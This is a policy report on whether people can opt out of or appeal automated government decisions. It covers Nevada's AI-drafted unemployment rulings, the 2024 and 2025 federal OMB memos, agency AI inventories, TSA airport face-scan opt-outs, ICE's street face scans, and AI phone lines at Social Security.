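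Siemiatkowski also said in June 2025 that human customer service is "always going to be a VIP thing", like hand-stitched clothing. An ITPro article said this sounded like a nightmare for everyone else. This reverses the two tiers, with people serving customers who can pay and software serving those who can't. Klarna says it will offer the human option to everyone, but a company that sees human contact as a luxury could easily start to charge for it. A fee for appeals against important decisions would discourage the people with the least money, who may also lose the most from a mistake.

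### Can AI do the reviewing?

If the main problem with human review is the cost of people's time, AI could reduce that cost. Nevada is trying this in unemployment appeals. Its employment agency signed a $2.6 million contract for a Google tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents, checks the law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. The referee, a state employee who held the hearing, must approve the ruling. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described the tool as already in use. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that accuracy problems had delayed the tool and that the agency would start using it within weeks. A later opinion column in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, says the tool is now in use and claimants can't opt out.

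The savings depend on how long the referee spends checking. An agency official told Route Fifty that checking would take three to five minutes, but by March 2026 the agency's estimate was 10 to 30 minutes. Even a 30-minute check is much shorter than the three hours an appeal took on average without AI, but some appeals took only 10 minutes, and the new process could be slower for those. If the tool saves two and a half hours per case, at the same assumed $50 an hour, Nevada would need about 20,800 appeals to recover the $2.6 million, which is twice the 2024 backlog that has since been cleared.

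Critics doubt that a fast review can be a meaningful check. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes one who said the system would save time only if the review was "very cursory". An hour of testimony comes to perhaps 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee can't compare the draft with the transcript in five minutes, but she can compare it with her memory of the hearing. This gives her an advantage over the bail judges and doctors who had only a file or a score, although her memory will fade if she holds six hearings a day and sees the drafts a week later.

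The contract required the tool's rulings to be correct 90 percent of the time, as judged by state workers, and the agency wanted slightly better. At 90 percent, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts. If referees caught 80 percent of them, 200 people would get a wrong ruling, and if they caught half, 500 would. Whether this is worse than before depends on how often referees made mistakes on their own, which nobody seems to have published. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The agency says it has fixed both faults. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but a referee who rarely finds an error may stop looking. State senator Skip Daly said of the tool: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

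If the referee would have signed whatever the software drafted, then the software decided the appeal, even though a human signed the ruling. California's rules offer a useful minimum for human review. To qualify for the appeal exception, a firm must appoint a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, including whatever the person appealing has sent in, and has the authority to change the decision. Nevada's referees could meet that standard on paper. To find out whether they meet it in practice, the agency could slip some deliberately wrong drafts into their work and count how many they correct, with a safeguard to stop those drafts from going out. It could also ask referees to write down who should win, and why, before they see the draft, so that they decide the appeal themselves and the AI only saves them the work of writing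 the ruling.

AI could do more for people who never appeal. Suppose a second AI system checks all 100,000 denials in the earlier example for $1 each and flags 15,000 as doubtful, including 7,000 of the 10,000 wrong ones. Human reviewers then examine those 15,000 at $60 each and correct 80 percent of the errors among them. The agency spends $1 million in total and corrects 5,600 denials, at about $179 each. This is cheaper per correction than waiting for appeals and helps more than three times as many people, while a person still makes every final decision. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the second system detecting errors the first one missed, which it probably wouldn't do if both used the same faulty wage records.

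## What did the federal opt-out rule of 2024 require, and what is left of it?

From 1 December 2024 to 3 April 2025, federal agencies had to let people opt out of certain AI systems and deal with a person instead. The Trump administration then dropped that requirement. Agencies must still offer a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but their own records list few established appeal processes and contain many blanks.

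Both rules apply only to federal agencies, so neither would help Ruth with her unemployment claim, which a state agency handles. But suppose she also applies for a job as a cook at a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital that uses AI to screen applicants. Under the 2024 rule, she could generally have asked for a person to assess her application instead. If the AI's output led to her rejection, the VA would have had to tell her so and, where practicable, have a person reconsider the decision. Only the reconsideration requirement remains, and whether it applies depends on how the VA classifies the software.

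### From the Blueprint to a binding memo

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, to write minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Friedler and Selbst quote the order's list of practices, which came from the Blueprint and a federal framework for managing AI risks and were to apply "where appropriate". The list included "granting human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions made using AI", but not an opt-out. OMB required an opt-out anyway, probably drawing on the Blueprint.

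OMB published its 26-page draft two days after the order, so it had evidently started work earlier. Laws from 2020 and 2022 already required it to issue guidance on government AI. OMB released the final text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

Friedler and Selbst mark the phrases shared by the Blueprint and the memo, both of which Friedler worked on. Both texts offer "timely human consideration" through a "fallback and escalation system" for people who want to "appeal or contest" the system's effects on them. Their opt-out clauses both offer "a human alternative" and give weight to people's reasonable expectations and to the harm of having no alternative.

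However, OMB narrowed the Blueprint's promises when it copied them. The Blueprint offered human help when a system failed, when it made an error, or when someone wanted to contest the result. OMB kept only the help for people contesting a result. It also changed "remedy" to "potential remedy, if appropriate". The Blueprint covered software that only helps with a decision, but OMB's duties to individuals applied only to what it called rights-impacting AI. The output of such AI is "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organisation, and that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on their rights, opportunities or access to important services.

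OMB also excluded any system that follows only rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS was such a system. Under M-24-10, a federal agency could therefore have run an exact copy of it, with the same averaged wages and automatic fraud findings, without having to offer anyone an opt-out or a review. The 2025 memo also excludes these systems.

### What agencies had to offer

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the AI. For rights-impacting AI, the practices included notice, human review and an opt-out.

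An agency had to tell people when its use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. The notice had to include a clear way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. OMB accepted that immediate notice could be inappropriate, for example during an active criminal investigation.

"Where practicable" and where the law allowed it, the agency also had to provide timely human review, with a possible remedy, to anyone who wanted to contest the AI's negative effects on them. An agency that already had an appeals process could extend it to AI decisions, and the process was not supposed to place an unnecessary burden on the person using it. If the agency could not offer an appeal, it had to create some other form of human oversight. OMB did not set a time limit for the review or describe what powers the reviewer needed.

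The opt-out was the more ambitious duty. Agencies had to let people "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative", again where practicable. The option had to be prominent, readily available and accessible. A link at the top of Ruth's application form would probably have qualified, but a postal address in the hospital's privacy policy would not. OMB considered the opt-out especially important where people reasonably expected an alternative, or where not having one would limit their access to a service or cause unwarranted harm.

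The opt-out requirement exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. Without the exemption, fraudsters would opt out of fraud detection. Because of the word "solely", an agency that used one model both to spot fraud and to decide who qualified for a benefit could not have relied on the exemption. The exemption applied only to the opt-out, so people whom the software flagged could still expect notice and a review. OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that called for notice.

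An agency could also ask its chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency had to appoint, for a waiver. The officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Two further grounds applied only to the opt-out:

- A human alternative would make the service less fair, for example by putting a legally protected group at a disadvantage.
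- An opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency.

The officer had to "demonstrate" one of these, put the reasons in writing and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The fairness ground is easy to defend if the agency has compared the two routes. Undue hardship is much vaguer, because OMB did not say whether it meant a burden the agency could not bear or one it would rather avoid. The officer also worked for the agency that would bear that burden.

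An agency that didn't want to staff a human alternative may not have needed a waiver, which required paperwork and a report to OMB. The opt-out applied only "where practicable", and the clause did not require a written finding that it was impracticable. The agency could seemingly reach that conclusion without the paperwork or the report. Unlike the appeal clause, the opt-out clause also did not require a substitute.

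Ruth could not have sued the VA for ignoring any of this. M-24-10 bound agencies as an internal government instruction, and OMB wrote in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Ruth could complain, and OMB could press an agency to comply or switch the system off.

### What survived in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told OMB to revise its memo, M-24-10. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced it on 3 April. The new memo merged the separate categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, called "high-impact AI". The table compares the provisions that matter most to someone facing an automated decision.

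| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out before the decision | Required where practicable, with exemptions and waivers | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| Notice that AI led to an adverse decision | Required, with contact details and any right to appeal | No such duty |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Required "when appropriate", for all high-impact AI |
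| If no appeal is possible | The agency must create another form of human oversight | No specific substitute |
| Human oversight of the system | The agency must identify decisions that AI may not make without extra human oversight | Oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Staff training | Must help staff to combat problems such as automation bias | Must help staff to manage risks, with no mention of automation bias |
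| General waivers | Risk to safety or rights, or serious disruption of critical operations | The same grounds, which the agency must recertify every year |

The surviving appeal clause is in some ways stronger than the old one. Agencies must ensure that people have access to "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", and OMB no longer limits this to what is practicable. The clause also now covers AI that affects safety. But it includes the phrase "when appropriate" without defining it, and it is unclear whether the phrase applies to the review as well as the appeal. An agency could read it as permission to decide who gets either. The clause's heading mentions remedies, but the sentence that sets out the duty does not require one.

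Losing the notice may hurt people more than losing the opt-out. In Michigan, many people missed their chance to appeal because they never heard about the fraud finding. Other laws often require an agency to announce a refusal and explain how to challenge it, so a federal benefits applicant will usually learn of the decision, but she may not learn that the agency used AI to make it. If the hospital rejects Ruth, she will probably assume that a better cook applied, and she won't ask anyone to check whether the software misread her résumé.

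M-25-21 still mentions opting out in one place, its provision on pilots. An agency can run a pilot of limited scale and duration without following the minimum practices if its chief AI officer approves. When possible, people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt into and out of the pilot, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency should also apply the other practices where practicable.

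So if the VA tests its screening software on 200 applicants, it should let Ruth opt out where possible. If the trial goes well and the VA adopts the software everywhere, she loses that choice but gains a firmer claim to an appeal. This makes sense if an opt-out is a way of consenting to an experiment, as in a medical trial. It makes much less sense if an opt-out is meant to protect people whose circumstances the software handles badly, because they will still need that protection after the pilot ends.

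Agencies can still offer opt-outs, and other rules may require them. M-24-10 noted that separate guidance could call for an opt-out from some biometric identity checks, and replacing M-24-10 did not by itself cancel that guidance. M-25-21 still seems to be in force as of December 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memo about language models, refers agencies back to M-25-21's requirements.

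### Why did the opt-out go?

OMB did not explain why it removed the opt-out. Friedler and Selbst think the change reflects a move towards risk regulation, in which an agency tests and monitors a system as a whole and pays less attention to the rights of each person the system affects. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which also puts safety and fundamental rights into a single high-risk category. They also see a sign of this move in the fact that OMB removed both individual notice and the opt-out but kept testing, impact assessments and monitoring.

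This reading doesn't explain very well why the appeal survived, because an appeal is also an individual right. OMB kept a remedy for people who complain after a decision but removed the provisions that would have let them avoid it or learn how the agency had made it. That is narrower than a general retreat from individual redress, though the remaining right will be harder to use.

OMB may have made some cuts simply to shorten the memo. Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in M-24-10 and 9,700 in M-25-21, and note that merging the two categories made some passages redundant. For example, one passage of M-24-10 required agencies to monitor their systems, and another required them to monitor for discrimination. But M-24-10 did not repeat the opt-out duty elsewhere, and OMB wrote a new sentence about opting out of pilots, so it seems unlikely that OMB removed the general duty just to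 save space.

Cost and speed probably explain more. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and says that risk policies should contain only the requirements necessary for trustworthy use. An opt-out requires staff who can handle a case from the beginning, whereas agencies can often add AI decisions to an existing appeals process. A government that wanted to adopt AI quickly and keep some protection would therefore probably drop the opt-out first. This is an inference from what OMB kept and cut, since it published no cost comparison.

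The opt-out also had a weaker legal basis than much of the rest. The laws of 2020 and 2022 require OMB to issue guidance on government AI. An order from Trump's first term, which neither president has revoked, set up the public inventories of AI systems. Friedler and Selbst argue that the administration couldn't have dropped civil rights from the memo entirely, because the 2020 law and that order both mention them. The opt-out seems to have had no comparable support, and even Biden's order did not list it.

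The memo kept most of the system for managing AI but dropped the human alternative, which would have let Ruth avoid the software altogether. Friedler and Selbst see mainly continuity, including the rule that an agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expected the single category to make classification easier for agencies. But he also saw a "clear tension" between the memo's aims and reports that the new administration was using AI to help decide which federal employees should keep their jobs.

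### Did agencies comply with the 2024 rule?

According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies had reported 227 uses of AI that affected rights or safety by 16 December 2024, and OMB had granted compliance extensions of up to a year for 206 of them (91 percent). OMB replaced the memo in April 2025, so many of those extensions would have outlasted the rule.

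The 91 percent figure is probably too high for the government as a whole. By 23 January 2025, the number of covered uses had risen by 124 to 351, according to OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. That increase is exactly the number listed for the Department of Justice, which suggests the December count left that department out. Friedler and Selbst report that the Justice Department took no extensions. If no other agency received more extensions in the meantime, about 59 percent of covered uses had one.

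An extension also didn't mean that an agency had no opt-out or appeal. Agencies most often asked for more time to carry out independent evaluations, deal with emerging risks and complete impact assessments. And an agency that took no extension had not necessarily done careful work. The Justice Department listed the key risks of every active system it had to assess as "None". These systems included biometric tools and ShotSpotter, which uses AI to detect gunshots and has a well-known problem with false alerts. The VA had extensions for almost all of its covered uses, yet Friedler and Selbst found its completed assessments thoughtful. Its assessment of a model that predicts veterans' risk of suicide warned that clinicians might rely on the score too much, and described showing them the risk factors behind it.

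The only government-wide figure for human alternatives came from the federal chief information officer. Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, reported that nearly half of rights-impacting uses had a process "to appeal or contest an AI system's outcome and/or opt-out". Because of the "and/or", this would be true even if all of those uses offered an appeal and none offered an opt-out. As of mid-December, two weeks after the deadline, more than half of rights-impacting uses had reported neither, though some of those were presumably exempt or not yet in operation. The figure does not show how many people the opt-out rule helped, or whether any agency created a new way to reach a human because of it.

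### What the 2025 inventory shows

M-25-21 gave agencies a new deadline of 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. The best evidence of what they did is the inventory that each agency publishes. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally built from OMB's combined data file for 2025, lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies classified 445 as high-impact. For those 445, it gives these answers to the question of whether people can appeal:

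| Appeal process | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 16 | 4% |
| In progress | 78 | 18% |
| Not applicable | 34 | 8% |
| No answer | 317 | 71% |

The totals are reliable. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also counted 445 high-impact uses, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave the same share of the inventory, about 12 percent. Only AI Analytics broke down the appeal answers, and it had to sort agencies' varied wording into these four groups.

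The share of high-impact systems that allow an appeal may be higher than 4 percent. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to answer the questions about risk only for high-impact systems in full use. They could leave the answers blank for systems still in development or in a pilot, and AI Analytics does not separate high-impact systems by stage. Across the whole inventory, agencies listed more systems in development (1,479) than in full use (1,040), so the guidance may have allowed many of the blanks.

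The VA reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half of the government's total. In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the VA had uploaded a new version of its inventory, with added risk management sections filled in for 90 high-impact systems in full use. The VA did not have to fill them in for the remaining 125 or so. If OMB's combined file still contained the VA's earlier version, without those sections, the VA would account for 215 of the 317 blanks. Ninety of those would now have answers and 125 would be permissible, leaving 102 blanks at other agencies.

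But the stage of development doesn't explain all the missing answers. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of high-impact systems in full use lacked some of the required information about managing risks. The missing information may have concerned testing or training rather than appeals, and the analysis came out only 12 days after the deadline, so it can't reflect every later update. Still, it shows that many agencies had left required questions blank.

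Among the 128 uses with an answer, only one in eight had an established appeal process. For most of the others, agencies said that one was in progress. Some of the "not applicable" answers are probably reasonable, since agencies could report that the law ruled out an appeal, and some high-impact systems don't make decisions that anyone would appeal. For example, the VA uses AI to help review the results of colonoscopies. A patient who doubts the result needs a second doctor to look at the images rather than a formal appeal.

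The 16 established processes also can't be compared directly with the "nearly half" that Martorana reported a year earlier. Her figure included opt-outs as well as appeals and covered only rights-impacting AI, while the later count covers only appeals and includes safety-impacting AI. The apparent fall therefore doesn't prove that agencies closed appeal routes.

Other agencies' updates were mixed. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the April deadline. The Department of Labor said it had complied fully and had paused or ended any use that did not comply. The State Department's two remaining high-impact systems met some of the requirements, but their entries had no information about an appeal process. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates, although together they account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, including a face recognition app used by immigration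 officers. Agencies hardly ever used waivers, so most of those that had not complied had not publicly claimed an exception.

Agencies reported all of these figures about their own systems. OMB asks whether an appeal process exists, but not how many people have used it, how long they waited or how often they won. An agency could report a process as established even if nobody had heard of it. OMB also no longer asks about opt-outs, so the inventory can't show whether agencies that created them for the 2024 rule have kept them.

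### Which systems count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, an agency must offer an appeal only if it classifies the AI as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it for certain purposes, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits, detecting benefit fraud or screening job applicants. But the AI's output must also be "a principal basis" for the decision, and an agency can overcome the presumption by documenting why it isn't. Agencies had done this for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory.

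Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 85 percent were classified as high-impact in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department, and moved eight others into the high-impact category. In more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. So there was no mass reclassification, although Brookings could match only some of the systems.

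OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a hiring decision can have several, such as a software score, an interview and a reference. An agency that looks for only one can nearly always name the official who signed the decision, and conclude that the software is not high-impact. OMB tried to prevent this by stating that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but the agency decides whether its software qualifies.

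Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler said that it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The criticism is sound, but it also applies to the 2024 rule, because M-24-10 defined rights-impacting AI by whether its output was a principal basis for a decision. Evidence on human review makes the test look even weaker, because software can determine many outcomes while remaining, on paper, only one of the things an official considers. Bail judges in Kentucky were free to ignore an algorithm's recommendations, but the recommendations still changed their decisions considerably.

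Some reclassifications seem reasonable. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two general-purpose office assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. Neither kind of software normally makes decisions about members of the public. It is harder to understand why the Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its 447 uses of AI as high-impact.

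Hiring is now the clearest test of how far agencies will take the exception. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, so the advice seems to depend on a distinction between supporting a decision and being a principal basis for it. Suppose the VA's software ranks Ruth 180th out of 200 applicants, and a manager reads only the top 20 applications. The VA could say that the software merely supported the manager's final choice. But no person has considered Ruth's application, and if the VA follows the advice when it classifies the software,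 M-25-21 gives her no right to ask that someone do so.

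## How does opting out work at airports, government log-ins and benefits phone lines?

Travellers can still refuse a face scan at American airport checkpoints, even though federal agencies lost their general duty to offer an opt-out 20 months ago. In *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, Miller (2026) wrote in late November that refusing would almost certainly have no major repercussions. But many travellers don't know they can refuse, some officers discourage it, and the choice rests on a policy that the government could change. Taxpayers who log in to an online account can also avoid automated face matching. Callers to Social Security have to go through an automated agent before reaching a person.

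### The face check and the manual check

*Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025) gives the fullest account of the airport system. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog, issued the report in May without a vote because the board had too few members to hold one. By then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Homeland Security agency that runs airport checkpoints, had more than 2,100 face-scanning devices at over 250 airports.

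Suppose Ruth is going through airport security. She puts her driver's licence into a reader, which checks her name and date of birth against that day's bookings. A camera photographs her, and software on the device compares the photo with the one on her licence. The officer's screen shows both photos, whether they match, and any instructions for extra screening. If they don't match, or the camera fails, the officer compares her face with the licence by eye. The device normally deletes her photo when the officer starts on the next traveller, but during occasional tests the department keeps photos for up to two years.

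To opt out, Ruth has to tell the officer before the camera takes her picture. The officer should then turn the camera off and do the comparison by eye. Under TSA's policy she shouldn't lose her place or have to join a longer queue.

This opt-out covers only the photo, so Ruth's licence still goes into the reader and software still checks her booking. Before she reached the airport, TSA had also compared her details with the government's terrorist watchlist to decide whether she needed extra screening. Opting out of the photo doesn't change that decision, which could affect her much more than a failed face match.

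TSA also has a system that identifies travellers from a live photo instead of a document, by comparing the photo with a gallery of a few thousand people due at the airport that day. TSA was testing it at 10 airports in spring 2025. Travellers in TSA's PreCheck programme have to opt in through an airline's app, so someone who ignores the offer gets the ordinary check. PCLOB's staff considered opting in "inherently less intrusive" but accepted that the ordinary face check might work only as an opt-out. TSA is still adding machines. In *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, Liang (2026) reported new biometric gates in September.

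### Is the human check as good?

The software probably makes fewer mistakes than the officers. In government laboratory tests of the ordinary check, it wrongly matched two different people at most once in 100,000 comparisons and failed to match the same person less than 1 percent of the time. In another test it correctly matched 99.4 percent of participants, and most of the failures happened because it hadn't captured a usable image. Failed matches were most common among West African people, at 0.21 percent, compared with an average of 0.19 percent. PCLOB's staff concluded that such software can outperform trained humans in good light, when people look straight at a good camera.

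For an honest traveller, a mistake usually means a short delay while the officer looks at the licence. Letting an impostor through is more serious because it puts other passengers at risk. Someone travelling on a cousin's licence has a reason to opt out if officers are easier to fool than the face-matching system. PCLOB's staff knew of no tests of how well officers spot impostors at working checkpoints, so they recommended covert tests.

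The staff still thought the face check should stay voluntary for everyone. Beth Williams, the board's only remaining member, agreed that a traveller may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The risk from impostors also seems a weak argument for making the check compulsory at the moment, since an impostor could choose an airport without the devices, where officers still check everyone by eye. TSA needs 3,585 devices to cover every lane, and at the funding levels of early 2025 it didn't expect to have them all in operation until the 2049 fiscal year.

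### What happens when travellers refuse

In the only count that PCLOB's staff could cite, a TSA test in summer 2019, 0.18 percent of about 13,000 travellers opted out, or roughly 23 people. TSA had informed travellers of the choice through signs and officers, so ignorance can't easily explain the low figure, although some people may have worried about holding up the queue. TSA's devices don't currently count opt-outs. The staff knew of no technical reason why they couldn't, and recommended that TSA publish the number.

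*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analysed 420 online scorecards that travellers submitted to the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group concerned with harm from AI. The scorecards covered trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and early June 2025. TSA's policy is that both signs and officers should make it clear that travellers can opt out, but in 99 percent of the scorecards, travellers said no officer had told them so. About 56 percent of respondents hadn't seen a sign about opting out, and almost half of those who had seen one still felt they hadn't received clear information.

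Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded (82 percent), 29 failed and 13 weren't sure what had happened. Of the 174 who didn't ask, 83 didn't know they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance, 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences, and the other eight gave none of these reasons.

Of the 192 people in the survey who chose to describe how officers had treated them, 130 (67 percent) reported bad treatment. That is 31 percent of all respondents. Twenty-seven people said that officers took them aside for extra screening after they opted out, and for one of them the delay contributed to a missed flight. Another 23 said that officers gave them false information, such as that the scan was compulsory or that refusing would put them on a list.

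Two accounts from Las Vegas in March 2025 suggest that the experience of opting out depends heavily on the officer. One traveller described an officer who closed her lane, took about ten minutes over the check and advised the traveller to "consider just allowing the photo next time". In the other account, the officer answered, "That's fine, you just have to tell me."

These percentages don't describe travellers in general. The League, which wants TSA to stop using face recognition, gathered the scorecards through a campaign that told people about their right to opt out and advertised the survey on social media and in newsletters. People who dislike the scans or had a bad experience were therefore more likely to respond. Of the respondents who gave a clear answer, 58 percent had asked to opt out, more than 300 times the rate in TSA's 2019 test.

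If the accounts are honest, the sample still shows that officers at American airports have refused or ignored requests that TSA's policy told them to accept. It can't show how often this happens, and the 82 percent success rate could be too low or too high. Angry travellers had more reason to fill in a scorecard, which would make the rate too low. But many respondents had learned about their rights from the campaign, and less confident travellers might give up sooner, which would make it too high.

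Travellers have complained to TSA about similar problems. The agency found 97 complaints that mentioned face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, including some about missing signs and officers who gave wrong information about opting out. That is very few for an agency that receives about 2,000 complaints a day, but its complaint forms had no category for face recognition, so travellers had to choose something like "screening" or "civil rights". Buolamwini and colleagues argue that the 864 responses they have received since 2023 show that the official count was too low. They may be right, but unlike TSA they actively sought responses, which could also explain their higher total.

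TSA could settle the question fairly cheaply by sending people to randomly chosen checkpoints to ask for the manual check. If 12 percent of 400 such visits failed, the true failure rate would probably be between 9 and 15 percent. PCLOB similarly recommended regular independent assessments of signs, training and staff compliance.

Even a successful opt-out may not keep a traveller's data safe. The DHS inspector general announced an audit of the technology in January 2025 (DHS OIG, 2025). The detailed findings are classified, but the public summary reports a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' data, according to Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*. Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*, apparently covering the same audit, reported that a contractor could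 extract images of passports and driver's licences without TSA knowing. Ruth has to put her licence in the reader even if she refuses the photo, so opting out probably wouldn't have protected her from this.

### Who guarantees the choice?

Homeland Security set out the opt-out in Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023. The directive required the department to let US citizens opt out of face recognition when it was used to verify identity for purposes other than law enforcement. The department had to offer them another process that imposed no more burden than the verification required. It also had to provide a fallback for resolving the software's results. TSA offered the opt-out to travellers generally, not only to citizens.

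The Department of Homeland Security's directive on face recognition and face capture was still on the department's website on 14 February 2025 but was removed soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. When PCLOB's staff asked whether the directive was still official policy, the department could not tell them. The staff urged the department to restore it or issue a similar one quickly. In February 2026, WIRED reported that the department had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition. This suggests that the directive no longer binds anyone, although its formal status remains unclear.

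That uncertainty matters because the staff had treated the directive as an obstacle to compulsory scans. TSA would have needed to get it changed or repealed before requiring them. Without the directive, the opt-out depends mainly on TSA's own policy. The agency told the staff it had no plans to make face recognition compulsory, but David Pekoske, a former head of TSA, had publicly suggested that all travellers would eventually have to use biometrics.

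Congress could protect the choice to opt out by law. In November 2023, Senators John Kennedy and Jeff Merkley proposed the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, arguing that passengers were largely unaware they could opt out. Senators reintroduced it in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a September blog post from Bureaucracy Times, complained that the bill to fix the programme had been in committee for years, apparently meaning this one. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

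### Scans that people can't refuse

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on people it stops in the street, and they have no right to refuse. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported this from an internal Homeland Security document. The department stores the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

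An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, the government system that TSA also uses to identify travellers without a document. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search for them in another database. The department keeps a photo even if it matches nobody, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the document. WIRED reported that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, and that the app can't reliably verify who someone is. The airport accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well the app works, because people at a checkpoint stand still in good light and look at the camera.

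Directive 026-11 would not have given these people an opt-out, because that right applied only outside law enforcement. This limit is reasonable for the same reason that fraud detection needs an exemption from opt-outs. But an officer can still examine a person's documents and listen to their explanation before acting on a match, and the person can have a way to challenge a mistake afterwards.

The directive did offer some protection of this kind by stating that face recognition should not be the sole basis for civil enforcement, which covers most immigration cases. Losing that rule could matter much more than lacking an opt-out for someone the app misidentifies. Ruth could be detained after a false match in the street, whereas after a failed match at an airport she takes her licence to an officer.

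In June 2026 the trade publication Biometric Update reported that ICE planned to give local police a face recognition app, probably Mobile Fortify. More than 1,000 state and local agencies that help with immigration enforcement could receive it. It was unclear how ICE would train officers or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match.

### Logging in

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, planned in 2022 to make face matching compulsory for online accounts. Taxpayers would have had to send a video selfie to ID.me, a private company whose software would compare it with their photo ID. After objections from members of Congress and privacy groups, the IRS announced on 7 February 2022 that it would move away from the plan. Two weeks later it said people could instead verify their identity in a live video interview, without giving any biometric data.

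The interview is a real human alternative, but the taxpayer needs a camera and a decent internet connection, and someone must be free to take the call. During the pandemic, some people claiming unemployment benefits waited hours for an ID.me video call. Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service, lets people start online and then show their documents at a participating post office. This helps people who can't manage a video call, if they have a participating post office nearby.

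The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets the identity standards that federal agencies follow. Its 2025 revision requires consent before a provider collects biometrics and allows providers to reach the middle level of assurance without automated face comparison, for example by mailing a code to an address they have confirmed. This would let Ruth avoid the face scan, but no person would consider her case. If the system rejected her because she had recently moved, she would still need to reach someone who could resolve the problem.

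### Reaching a person by phone

In 2025 the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, put an AI agent on its national phone line. The agency said that waits were shorter and that the AI handled many calls without staff. Some callers complained that it misunderstood them and made it hard to reach a person.

Both accounts can be true, because the usual figures leave out many callers. Suppose 100 people call a benefits line. The AI agent ends 40 of the calls, 20 people hold for 10 minutes and reach a person, 30 accept a callback that comes two hours later, and 10 give up. If the agency counts only the people who held, its average wait is 10 minutes. If it includes the callbacks, the average is 76 minutes. The 10 people who gave up don't appear in either figure.

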